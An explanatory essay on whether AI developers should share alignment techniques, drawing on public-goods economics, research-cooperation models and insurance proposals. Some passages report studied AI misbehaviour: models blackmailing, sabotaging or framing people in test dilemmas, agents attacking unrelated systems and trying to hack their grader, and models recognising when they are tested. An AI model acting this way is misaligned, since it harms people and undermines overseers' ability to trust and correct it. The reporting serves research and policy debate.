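# Whether alignment techniques should be shared as a precompetitive commons

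## What would a precompetitive commons of alignment techniques be?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They compete for customers, staff and investment. Each also researches alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developer or users intend, and checking that it does. Under a precompetitive commons, developers would still compete over their products but would share their alignment methods, so that all of them could apply one company's improvement to their own models.

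The idea predates today's systems. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 called for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among AI researchers and developers. For *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers and ethicists, who all agreed with the principle and worried mostly about how to carry it out. More recently, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* urged frontier developers to share their safety research and what they learn about new risks.

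If a developer finds a training method that makes its models deceive less, it can publish the method, show it to a few rivals, sell it or keep it secret. Two methods of roughly this kind are already public. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one that trains a model to admit misbehaviour but does not prevent the misbehaviour itself. After its ordinary answer, the model writes a separate confession reporting whether it followed its instructions or cut corners. A scoring program grades the confession only for honesty, and admissions in it do not lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

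Anthropic's method changes the model's behaviour itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so in 22% of trials. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas cut the rate only to 15%. Training the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas cut it to about 1%, with far less data. The tests do not measure deception specifically, but a company with a result like this faces the same choice about whether to share it with rivals. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls withholding such work *safety hoarding*, and suggests that the motives include a reputation as the only safe developer and a head start if the law tightens.

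### What kind of good a technique is

Both methods are alignment techniques. A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people from using a model to cause harm, such as a filter on requests and answers. The distinction matters for sharing because people trying to get around a safeguard can read about it too. In training, though, the two overlap. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on exercises in refusing harmful requests. When they added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need to use, its scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster.

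Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the four combinations in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, with examples such as oil and fish. The table adds examples from AI.

| | Excludable: the holder can keep others out | Non-excludable: nobody can keep others out |
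|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous: use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve, or time on a developer's chips | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| **Non-rivalrous: use leaves as much as before** | Club good: a satellite network, or a technique that only some developers know | Public good: a stable climate, or a published technique |

An alignment technique always belongs in the bottom row, since ten developers can use the same method and none of them has less of it. Its column depends on whether the developer keeps it secret or publishes it. Outsiders can observe how a finished model behaves, but they cannot easily work out the data and scoring rules behind it. A developer can therefore exclude rivals by controlling its documents, its servers and what its staff may say, though imperfectly, because people change jobs and talk. Publishing the technique ends this control, because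 copies cost almost nothing and the developer cannot choose who reads them or take the knowledge back. (A patent may still give it a legal right to restrict use.) A company that publishes thus pays for all of the work, while the benefits go partly to others. This leaves room for free-riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it.

"Commons" has a looser meaning in this debate than "common good" has in the table. It means a resource that a whole group may use and must somehow maintain. Techniques don't run out with use, as fish stocks can, but they can go out of date. Kutasov and colleagues warn that methods that work on current models may become less effective, or need changes, as models grow more capable, so someone has to keep testing the old methods and pay for new ones.

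"Precompetitive" describes work that rivals do together because none of them expects to compete on it. Whether a technique is precompetitive therefore depends on companies' expectations, which can change. If customers start to choose a model because it deceives less, the method behind it becomes a selling point. Companies can also cooperate on one thing and compete on another. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the business term "coopetition" for this, and note that companies can stop competing over how little to spend on safety and still compete in research and development. It is less obvious where to draw the line. When Conn raised that question in 2017, one of her interviewees, Susan Craw of Robert Gordon University, thought that the Asilomar principle might work better in universities than in industry, where competitive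 advantage matters more.

### The layers of a technique

A developer that agrees to "share a technique" could be offering anything from one sentence to several months of its engineers' time, a range that Anthropic's method illustrates.

The *idea* fits in a line: teach a model to reason about other people's dilemmas, and it will behave better in its own.

The *recipe* is the procedure that puts the idea into practice. Here it has six steps, which start from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave:

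1. Break the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve that draft.
5. Generate a reply under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude rewrite the reply with the relevant section in front of it.

Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misbehaviour to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the last step, raised it to 19%, almost as high as the untreated model's rate. A rival that knew the idea but not the last step might have tried it, seen almost no effect and given up.

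The *training data* comes next, in this case conversations totaling about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *Teaching Claude Why* prints one of these conversations, picked at random. A rival with the full set could skip the recipe, but it would be training its model on Anthropic's view of good character, which may differ from its own.

*Code and tools* include the software that runs the training, the simulated tasks on which the model practises, and the tests that show whether it improved. Anthropic's researchers published many of the prompts they used, which serve much of the purpose of code because the process consists largely of instructions to a model. But Askell and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reason not to release code closely tied to its proprietary infrastructure.

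The rest is *tacit knowledge*, which practitioners have but papers do not convey. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other organisations may find that details matter in ways the researchers have not documented, or that a different starting model responds differently. Some of this know-how can be written down. In their published notes, presumably informed by reading many bad drafts, the researchers tell Claude that real users rarely introduce themselves by name and forbid it to call its invented characters Chen or Johnson.

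### Forms of sharing

Open publication turns whatever layers it includes into a public good. It can take forms other than a finished paper. For example, OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced a blog for safety work that the company would otherwise not have published, and which it likens to a lab notebook.

In a members' pool, companies share techniques with each other but not with outsiders, which makes the techniques a club good. The obvious venue is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

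In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of joint safety research, a bilateral exchange in which each company tested the other's models. The aim, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*, was to find blind spots in each company's internal evaluations. From test findings like these, a developer can learn that its model misbehaves without learning how to train a better one.

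Under a licence, the owner lets others use the technique on stated terms, such as a fee, a ban on passing the material on, or a duty to share improvements. An open licence offers the same terms to everyone. Licences suit code, data and patented inventions better than bare ideas, which the law does little to protect.

A developer can mix these forms, for example by publishing the idea and the recipe, licensing the data and keeping the code private. Tacit knowledge is the hardest layer to share in any of these forms, and the surest way is probably for people from both companies to work on the same problem. Askell and colleagues distinguish this active collaboration, which they found to be limited in 2019, from the much larger amount of implicit collaboration that happens when researchers read each other's papers.

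### The early case for cooperation

Amanda Askell and her two coauthors all listed OpenAI as their affiliation on that 2019 paper, and Askell also co-wrote Anthropic's 2026 study. They start from ordinary products, where customers, courts and regulators make it costly to sell something dangerous. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers cannot judge how risky a complex model is, developers and regulators have trouble measuring the risk themselves, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. If the first company to finish also gains the most, one company might cut its spending on safety to move faster. That would worsen its rivals' prospects, so they would cut theirs too. The companies would end up in much the same order as before, with riskier systems.

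The paper sets this out as a game between two companies. To *cooperate* is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and to *defect* is to let it drop. For the first company, let *a* be the value of the outcome if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it puts the probability that the other will cooperate at *p*, it should cooperate when

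*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five things therefore favour cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), more to gain together (a higher *a*), less to lose from being the only careful one (a higher *b*), less to gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower *c*), and a worse outcome if everyone cuts corners (a lower *d*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's payoff is *a* = 4 if both companies cooperate by developing carefully, *b* = 0 if it cooperates alone, *c* = 3 if it defects alone, and *d* = 2 if both defect. If the other company cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* and defecting is worth 2 + *p*, so the company should cooperate only if it thinks *p* is more than two-thirds. If a shared method makes careful development cheaper, so that a company loses less by being careful alone and *b* rises to 1, the threshold falls to one half. If defecting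 has a higher payoff whatever the other company does, no amount of trust is enough, and the payoffs themselves have to change.

In this model a company can cooperate just by continuing to invest in safety, without telling its rivals anything. Sharing methods is part of one of the paper's four strategies, joint work on research and engineering problems. The other three are to correct mistaken beliefs about the scope for cooperation, to open more of AI development to oversight, and to reward high safety standards. Askell and colleagues expect joint work to produce solutions to safety problems and to build trust, because each company can see what the others are working on. They say it must comply with antitrust law and must not create security problems for the participants. They prefer openness that increases step by step as each side sees the other reciprocate, and they don't want everything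 in the open.

The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and its authors concede that it may not. Later modelling reaches a similar result for races in which the winner gets a large prize. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that firms may all prefer a slower, safer race that none can bring about alone, but that one firm's credible commitment to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too.

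### Positions in the dispute

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* makes the plainest argument for sharing by default, though it is about rival nations, not companies. It recommends that a country keep secret what makes its models powerful and publish what keeps them under control. On this view, if the United States published a better way to detect deceptive outputs, its adversaries would be less likely to lose control of their models, and the United States would keep its lead because the method does not help anyone train a bigger model.

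Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather have developers compete on safety, and calls the result a "race to the top" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Developers can compete this way without keeping their techniques secret. Anthropic published its training method, and the researchers behind it hope that other developers will apply similar techniques.

Others would share selectively, within a trusted group. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that frontier developers could avoid a race to the bottom by working together on safer AI, and acknowledges that they fear antitrust scrutiny. One reason to limit sharing to a small group is that some safety work also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement. Anyone who receives such work may also gain the capabilities.

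Critics of the industry distrust any cooperation that the companies run themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves at all, and notes that Amodei, who proposes rules for the race, heads the company currently winning it. He agrees that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but wants regulation to change those incentives. Karpf was writing about plans to slow AI development, but the same doubt applies to a pool of safety methods whose members decide who may join and what to disclose.

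## Why might rival developers underinvest in shared safety research?

Sharing alignment techniques is of little use unless someone funds the research that produces them. AI companies already fund safety research, but each may spend less than the companies as a group would want, and the public may want them to spend even more. Economists have long had an argument for expecting this. It identifies several causes of underspending, and a remedy for one can leave another in place.

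### What a developer leaves out of its sums

The argument draws on Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public goods, which everyone can use at once. An ordinary good is worth producing if some buyer values it at more than it costs, whereas a public good is worth producing if its users' combined valuations exceed the cost, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains. A technique may therefore be worth producing for three developers even if none would pay for it alone. Asking users what they would pay doesn't reliably reveal how much they value the good. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's remark that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals", pretending to want the good less than he does. A developer that expects to be charged has the same reason to understate what it would pay.

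Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), applied similar reasoning to research, which produces information. If information costs nothing to pass on, it is best used when everyone gets it free, but then nobody earns anything by finding it. If the inventor keeps it secret or charges for it, fewer people use it than could. Arrow concluded that a market economy tends to produce too little invention and to underuse the inventions it has.

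Selling the information is also difficult. Buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A developer could hardly convince a rival's engineers that a training method works without telling them most of it. The developer also fails to capture some of the value when other researchers build on its result. For this reason, Arrow was most pessimistic about basic research, whose only use is as an input to more research. By that logic, a finished training recipe is a better investment for a developer than an open-ended study of why models deceive, even if the study would help more people.

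Arrow also expected companies to do too little research because it may fail and that risk is hard to insure, since an insured company would try less hard to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects partly insures itself. The biggest AI developers are probably in that position, so I expect this part of the argument to matter least for them.

Neither argument so far covers people outside the industry, who may suffer much of the harm, as Askell and colleagues noted. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a product's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers who learn of a fault pay less or go elsewhere, which gives the company a commercial reason to fix it. Third parties, such as people who live near a polluting factory, mostly have to rely on the courts, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer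 that values a technique by its own savings will therefore undervalue it. Splitting costs between companies deals with the problem that Samuelson and Arrow described, but each company would still leave out some of the harm to third parties when deciding what the research is worth.

### Three developers and one technique

Suppose a technique costs 60 to develop and saves 40 for each of three developers that use it, by making expensive failures less likely. Together they would save 120 by spending 60. But a developer that funded the work alone would spend 60 to save 40, while the other two would each save 40 without spending anything, so none of them develops the technique.

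Now suppose that being the only company with the technique is worth another 30, perhaps because cautious customers prefer its model. A developer that keeps the method secret gains 70 for its 60, so it invests. Its two rivals go without savings of 80 that they could have had at almost no extra cost. If the 30 comes entirely from customers who left those rivals, the three companies together have spent 60 to save 40, and are 20 worse off than if nobody had bothered. (The public may still be safer.)

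A regulator who saw this might order the inventor to share. Sharing the existing technique would raise total savings from 40 to 120, but the order would also discourage developers from inventing the next one. Without the 30 gained from secrecy, a developer would expect to gain only 40 and wouldn't spend 60. Splitting the cost would make the next technique worth developing again, because each developer would pay 20, save 40 and come out 20 ahead, which is more than the 10 that one of them could have made in secret.

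| Arrangement | Net gain to a developer that invests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One pays, all use the technique | 40 − 60 = −20 | Nobody invests |
| One pays and keeps it secret | 40 + 30 − 60 = 10 | One developer has the technique |
| One pays and must share | 40 − 60 = −20 | Nobody invests |
| All three split the cost | 40 − 20 = 20 | All three have the technique |

The split is fragile, though, because each developer would rather let the other two pay. If two developers pay 30 each, they still come out 10 ahead, and the third gains the full 40 by reading their paper. To prevent this, they could agree that work starts only when all three have signed, or they could keep the results from anyone who hasn't paid. A developer that stayed out would then get nothing, so paying 20 to save 40 would look attractive.

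Samuelson's false signals can also lead members to reject a worthwhile project. Suppose they split the cost in proportion to the savings each reports. A member that reports 10 while the other two report 40 each pays less than 7. If all three report 10, their reported savings total 30, which is less than the cost, so they reject a project worth 120 to them.

Different numbers can change the outcome. If exclusivity is worth more than 40, a developer does better by doing the research alone and keeping it secret than by splitting the cost equally. If one developer is much larger than the others and would itself save 80, it will pay the 60 whatever they do. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they supply a public good regardless of who else contributes. They are writing about states, but a dominant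 AI company could be in the same position.

### Best shots and weakest links

In the example, one successful project is enough for everyone, but other public goods need effort from the whole group. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the usual case, where contributions add up, with best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, where only the smallest does. A city wall is a weakest-link good because attackers can climb it at its lowest point.

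Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse than usual for best-shot goods and milder for weakest-link goods. Someone who contributes too little to a weakest-link good lowers the amount everyone gets, including themselves, so they gain less by leaving the work to others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported it.

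Discovering an alignment technique is close to a "best-shot" public good, because once one company has found a good way to train a model to admit misbehaviour, a second company that finds the same method independently adds little. Protection against accidents may be closer to a "weakest-link" public good, because careful developers can't do much about damage from a careless developer's model.

The milder result for weakest links is less reassuring when developers differ. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the participant with the least to gain from safety, relative to its cost, sets the level for everyone, and the others have no reason to exceed it. If costs vary, larger groups do worse because they are more likely to include a participant whose safety costs are very high.

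Careful developers can have accidents too, so the weakest-link rule is only approximate. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a third has a 10% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one accident is 11.8%. Halving one careful developer's risk lowers that to 11.3%, while halving the careless developer's risk lowers it to 6.9%. A careful developer that fears the fallout from any accident therefore has a selfish reason to share its best technique with the careless one. Sharing helps only if the recipient was careless because safety was expensive. If it doesn't place much value on avoiding accidents, it may not use even a free technique.

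### When joint research exceeds rival research

Spillovers, the benefits of research that go to other firms, discourage a company from investing, while the hope of taking business from rivals encourages it. Whether companies would do more research together or apart depends on which effect is stronger. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d’Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides a standard model of this question.

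Two firms sell the same product at a price of *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their total output, so the price falls as they sell more. Each firm first chooses an amount of research, *x*, and then chooses how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit. For firm 1 the unit cost is

*A* − *x*₁ − *βx*₂.

The spillover parameter *β*, between 0 and 1, is the share of its rival's research that a firm gets for free. If *β* is 0.2, ten units of research by firm 2 help firm 1 as much as two units of its own. A firm pays *γx*²/2 for *x* units of research, so each additional unit is more expensive than the last.

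Working backwards from the sales stage, firm 1 will produce

*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*₁ + (2*β* − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*.

The last term contains the main result. Firm 2's research hurts firm 1 by making firm 2 a tougher competitor, but some of it also lowers firm 1's costs. On balance, firm 1 is worse off when *β* is below one half, which makes 2*β* − 1 negative, and better off when *β* is above one half.

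If the firms choose their research separately, each ignores this effect on the other and does

*x*\* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)].

If they choose research jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete on sales, each does

*x̂* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²].

The second amount is larger when 1 + *β* exceeds 2 − *β*, which means when *β* is above one half. With *a* − *A* = 9, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2, the amounts per firm are:

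| Spillover, *β* | Research when firms decide separately | Research when firms decide jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 2.81 |

With small spillovers, firms that agreed to cooperate on research would do less of it, because each would stop trying to get ahead of the other. With large spillovers, cooperation raises both research and output, so customers gain from lower prices. Even then, the firms do less research than would be best for themselves and their customers combined.

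Alignment research plausibly belongs at the high end of the scale, at least when developers publish it. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expected general, precompetitive research to spill over more than specific development work, because its results are harder for one firm to keep to itself. But a paper that leaves out tacit knowledge or a crucial step may give rivals much less than half the benefit. Developers also have some control over the spillover, since they decide what to publish, whereas the model takes *β* as given. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that later models should explain *β*, and note that a cooperative agreement can raise it, up to 1 if the firms merge their laboratories.

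The model concerns research that cuts production costs and, as its authors acknowledge, ignores many crucial aspects of research. It can apply to safety research if each unit sold carries an expected accident cost that the firm must pay, since a technique that lowers this cost works like any other saving, but it leaves out harm to outsiders. It also assumes that research always succeeds and that the two firms are the same size, though *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extends it to firms of unequal size. The threshold of one half is therefore a poor guide to when AI companies should pool their research. A more useful guide is the reasoning behind it, which is that cooperation increases research when a company's results help its rivals more than they hurt them.

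### An insurer that the developers own

Cristian Trout argues that this general reasoning applies to AI safety. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that offers insurance for AI, but the company did not fund the article. Competition pushes developers to fix faults that customers notice, such as invented facts. Trout expects it to do much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because preventing them gives a developer no dependable advantage over rivals. Exploratory research on such risks also has to be paid for up front, and rivals can easily benefit from its results.

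Trout's evidence that developers neglect safety includes press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This suggests underinvestment, but opinions about priorities don't show how much research a well-functioning market would fund. Trout writes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply.

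The *International AI Safety Report* gives further reason to doubt that the market will correct itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but that most such efforts remain voluntary. They also find that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested. Customers can't easily reward developers for safety when even specialists struggle to measure it.

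Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance, designed to push developers into forming a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own. Only the few companies at the frontier would have to insure, and only against specified catastrophic risks. Each company would need about $2 billion or more in cover. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse much beyond $500 million, and the rules would stop a developer from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Forming a mutual would then be the cheapest way to comply. If the companies failed to form one, the government could make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

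A mutual would pay for accidents at any of its members, so it would gain from a technique that made all of them safer. In the three-developer example, it could spend 60 from the premiums and give the technique to everyone. A developer could avoid paying its share only by giving up its insurance, and with it the right to operate. Trout describes the scheme as effectively a compulsory joint venture in safety research.

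Some historical evidence supports the compulsory part. From 1975, American nuclear operators had to help cover each other's largest losses, but they paid only after an accident. Trout notes that they formed a mutual insurer and an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

Even under this proposal, insurers would have trouble pricing risks this new, and Trout doesn't expect them to fund speculative ways of building AI that have no bearing on their members' current products. The proposal also depends heavily on liability law. If courts hold a developer liable only when it falls below the industry's usual standard, a single insurer for the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping that standard low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however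 careful it was. Cover of $2 billion also leaves out most of the cost of a very large catastrophe, so the mutual would still undervalue research that prevents one.

### Willing to share, but not to pay

Some people expect developers to share safety research voluntarily, because passing on a finished technique takes little effort and an accident at one company could hurt them all by frightening customers and bringing in stricter rules. Both claims are plausible. After Three Mile Island, the whole American nuclear industry suffered a public and regulatory backlash. Business customers find AI models hard to assess, so they might blame the technology rather than one supplier. But if customers could tell which developers were safe, an accident at a careless company might bring its more careful competitors more business.

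A shared reputation can also discourage openness. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out. According to Trout, the parties settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Companies whose reputations are linked might share their solutions freely but still hide the failures that show where solutions are needed.

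The earlier example can also include the harm that one developer's accident does to the others. Suppose each developer that uses the technique still saves itself 40, and now also saves each of the other two 20 because it is less likely to have an accident that hurts them. An inventor that keeps the technique secret gains 70, including 30 from exclusivity. If it shares the technique with both rivals, it gives up the 30 but gains 40 from their greater safety, for a total of 80, so it will share without being asked. The same is true whenever each rival's use of the technique is worth more than 15 to the inventor.

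A developer will also spend more on research than before, up to 80 on a technique like this one. The three developers together now gain 240, so a technique that costs 100 would be an excellent investment for the group, but no single developer would pay for it. Each still counts only a third of the joint benefit, as it did when the figures were 40 and 120, and the joint benefit doesn't include the savings to the public.

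OpenAI and Anthropic have both published training methods that they could have kept secret, so they share at least some research voluntarily. Those publications are weak evidence of whether companies invest enough in shared safety research, because if every developer leaves a project to the others, nobody does it and no paper shows that it is missing.

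## Does a developer gain more by keeping its safety methods to itself?

In the three-developer example, being the only company with a technique was worth 30 because cautious customers would prefer its model. Real developers gain a similar advantage only if people notice that one model is safer than another and act on it. Dario Amodei believes that people do act on such differences, and that their reactions also push rivals to improve.

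### The race to the top

In September 2026 Amodei described Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how one company's good behaviour is supposed to spread. Rivals can adopt its technical methods once it publishes them. Its responsible practices attract the best staff, which puts pressure on other companies to match them. Its public analyses of risk also help outsiders oversee the industry.

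Amodei's most detailed example is recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says a similar effect "sometimes" appears with customers and the media.

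This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. It doesn't name the practices or show how often a rival's interest led to a change. But some of Anthropic's critics accept part of it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed and still thinks that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. (Whether rivals also adopt published training methods is a separate question.)

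Once rivals have adopted one of Anthropic's safety methods, that method no longer gives anyone a reason to choose Anthropic, and the company needs a new one. This is good for the public if Anthropic keeps finding new methods.

### A lead in safety and a lead in capability

Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a company's lead gives it more power to raise its rivals' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. Publication creates a second tension, which he doesn't discuss there. If customers choose the safest model, a company wins them by being safer than its rivals, and publishing a safety method helps those rivals catch up.

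A developer can publish a method for making models more honest and still have the most capable model, so it loses sales only to the extent that buyers choose models for their safety. The more a race to the top leads customers to choose safer models, the more a developer loses by publishing.

Amodei doesn't always treat safety as a contest. His September essay discusses the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, although a company competing purely on safety might have used it in its sales pitch. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The essay also asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, which would leave them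 less to compete on.

### How a publisher can still come out ahead

A developer may gain from publishing a method even if every rival eventually copies it. Copying takes time, especially when the paper leaves out tacit knowledge, and the developer keeps its advantage until the others catch up. Researchers may also prefer to work where the methods are invented. If a regulator or a large customer later expects every developer to use the method, the one that invented it will already be using it.

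Publishing a method also makes a developer's safety claims easier to believe. A company that says it has a secret method for preventing deception is asking customers to take its word, whereas outside researchers can test a published method and report whether it works. A secret method improves a company's reputation only if people can see the results in the model's behaviour.

In the earlier example, secrecy left the inventor 10 ahead (40 + 30 − 60). Suppose the inventor publishes instead, and rivals need a third of the technique's useful life to copy it. The inventor then keeps 10 of the 30 and, without any gain in reputation, ends up 10 behind (40 + 10 − 60). Publishing beats secrecy if the gain in reputation is worth more than 20.

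Secrets also leak, and rivals make the same discoveries. If the others would find the technique on their own halfway through its useful life, secrecy brings the inventor only 15, a net loss of 5, so it would no longer do the research just to keep the result secret. A reputational gain worth more than 10 would now be enough for it to do the research and publish. Developers should therefore be more willing to publish results they expect rivals to reach soon anyway, if only to get the credit.

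### Why safety research stays inside

There is fairly good evidence that developers hold back some safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, a policy that covers much more than safety. Former researchers told them that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models.

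It is harder to establish why developers leave safety work unpublished, because outsiders rarely see the decisions. Most unpublished work probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to be worth writing up. An unpublished result is therefore weak evidence that a developer is hoarding safety methods.

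The two commercial motives mentioned earlier, a reputation as the only safe developer and a head start if the law tightens, are plausible but mostly speculative. The reputation helps sales only if buyers can tell the difference and care about it. A developer that expected a law against deceptive models could get a head start by keeping its method private until the law took effect, then continuing to sell while rivals looked for their own. In the meantime, those rivals would be running less safe models than they could have. The plan is also risky for the developer, because the law may come late or require something else, and by then a rival may have found the method or a new generation of models may have made it useless. A developer that expects stricter laws might do better to publish early, since a reputation for safety takes years to build.

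Fear of bad publicity is a stronger reason for secrecy. A developer that publishes a method for stopping its model from blackmailing people has to disclose that the model did so. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, and had also contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing, it attracted hostile news coverage. Companies that published no such tests did not have to explain such behavior. A company may keep even a commercially worthless method private to hide the problem that the method solves.

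### Crash data at self-driving car companies

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar kind of secrecy more directly in another industry. In *My Precious Crash Data*, they asked why companies that develop self-driving cars rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations by video, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half worked in the conventional car industry and half in specialist self-driving technology, and three had academic affiliations. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

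All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One complained that it makes no economic sense for test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data over and over. They didn't think privacy was the main obstacle, since most already blur the faces of people on the road. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies may use privacy as an excuse.

The larger obstacle was what others could learn from the data. One company's team looked for crashes with cyclists by searching its recordings for people lying on the ground, since a cyclist hit by a car will probably end up there. A rival with the dataset could learn that trick, and might also learn about unreleased sensors and the situations in which the company's cars fail. Crash data can also raise awkward questions about legal liability.

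The interviewees agreed that road safety is a public good but regarded what their companies had learned about it as private property. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution reaches the market first. The work is also expensive, and another interviewee described an annotation department of 600 to 700 people. Nobody reported using outside crash data to design vehicles.

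Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, so the sample may lean towards people who are comfortable discussing company practices. If so, the rest of the industry may be even more secretive. The interviews also reflect a Western view of the industry and record what employees believe about competition, not what a company would lose by sharing.

The comparison with AI works best for records of failure. Like a crash recording, a log of an AI agent breaking its instructions can reveal how the company builds its system, where the system is weak and who might be liable. A training method is easier to share without exposing the rest of the business, because the researchers choose what goes into the paper.

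Safety is also a larger part of what a self-driving car company sells. A crash can hurt the passenger, and regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road. An AI developer can sell a useful model without convincing customers that the model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so it has less to gain from keeping secret a method for preventing catastrophes.

Even in the car industry, several interviewees were more open to sharing data with academics, because their companies would get the credit with less exposure to competitors. An AI developer that publishes a method also gets the credit, but its competitors can read the method too.

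### Do customers pay for safety?

A business will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, but it will pay little to reduce a risk that everyone shares. Suppose choosing the more careful of two developers reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000. The reduction is worth $10 million to the world, but a customer that would bear a millionth of the damage should pay only $10 for it. A customer that cared about everybody's risk might pay more, but it would want the developer to share its method with other developers, so it would have no reason to reward secrecy.

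However, some alignment failures hurt customers directly. An agent that uses a company's computers for unauthorised work wastes the company's money, and may also be showing behaviour that would be catastrophic in a more capable model. A method that prevents this is valuable to customers even if they aren't concerned about catastrophic risks.

Recent evidence suggests that business buyers put their own requirements first, though it concerns misuse safeguards more than alignment. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) reports that a developer's terms for storing customers' data can matter more to corporate buyers than a model's benchmark scores. Many want "zero data retention", meaning that the developer doesn't store their data, which makes it harder for the developer to spot misuse.

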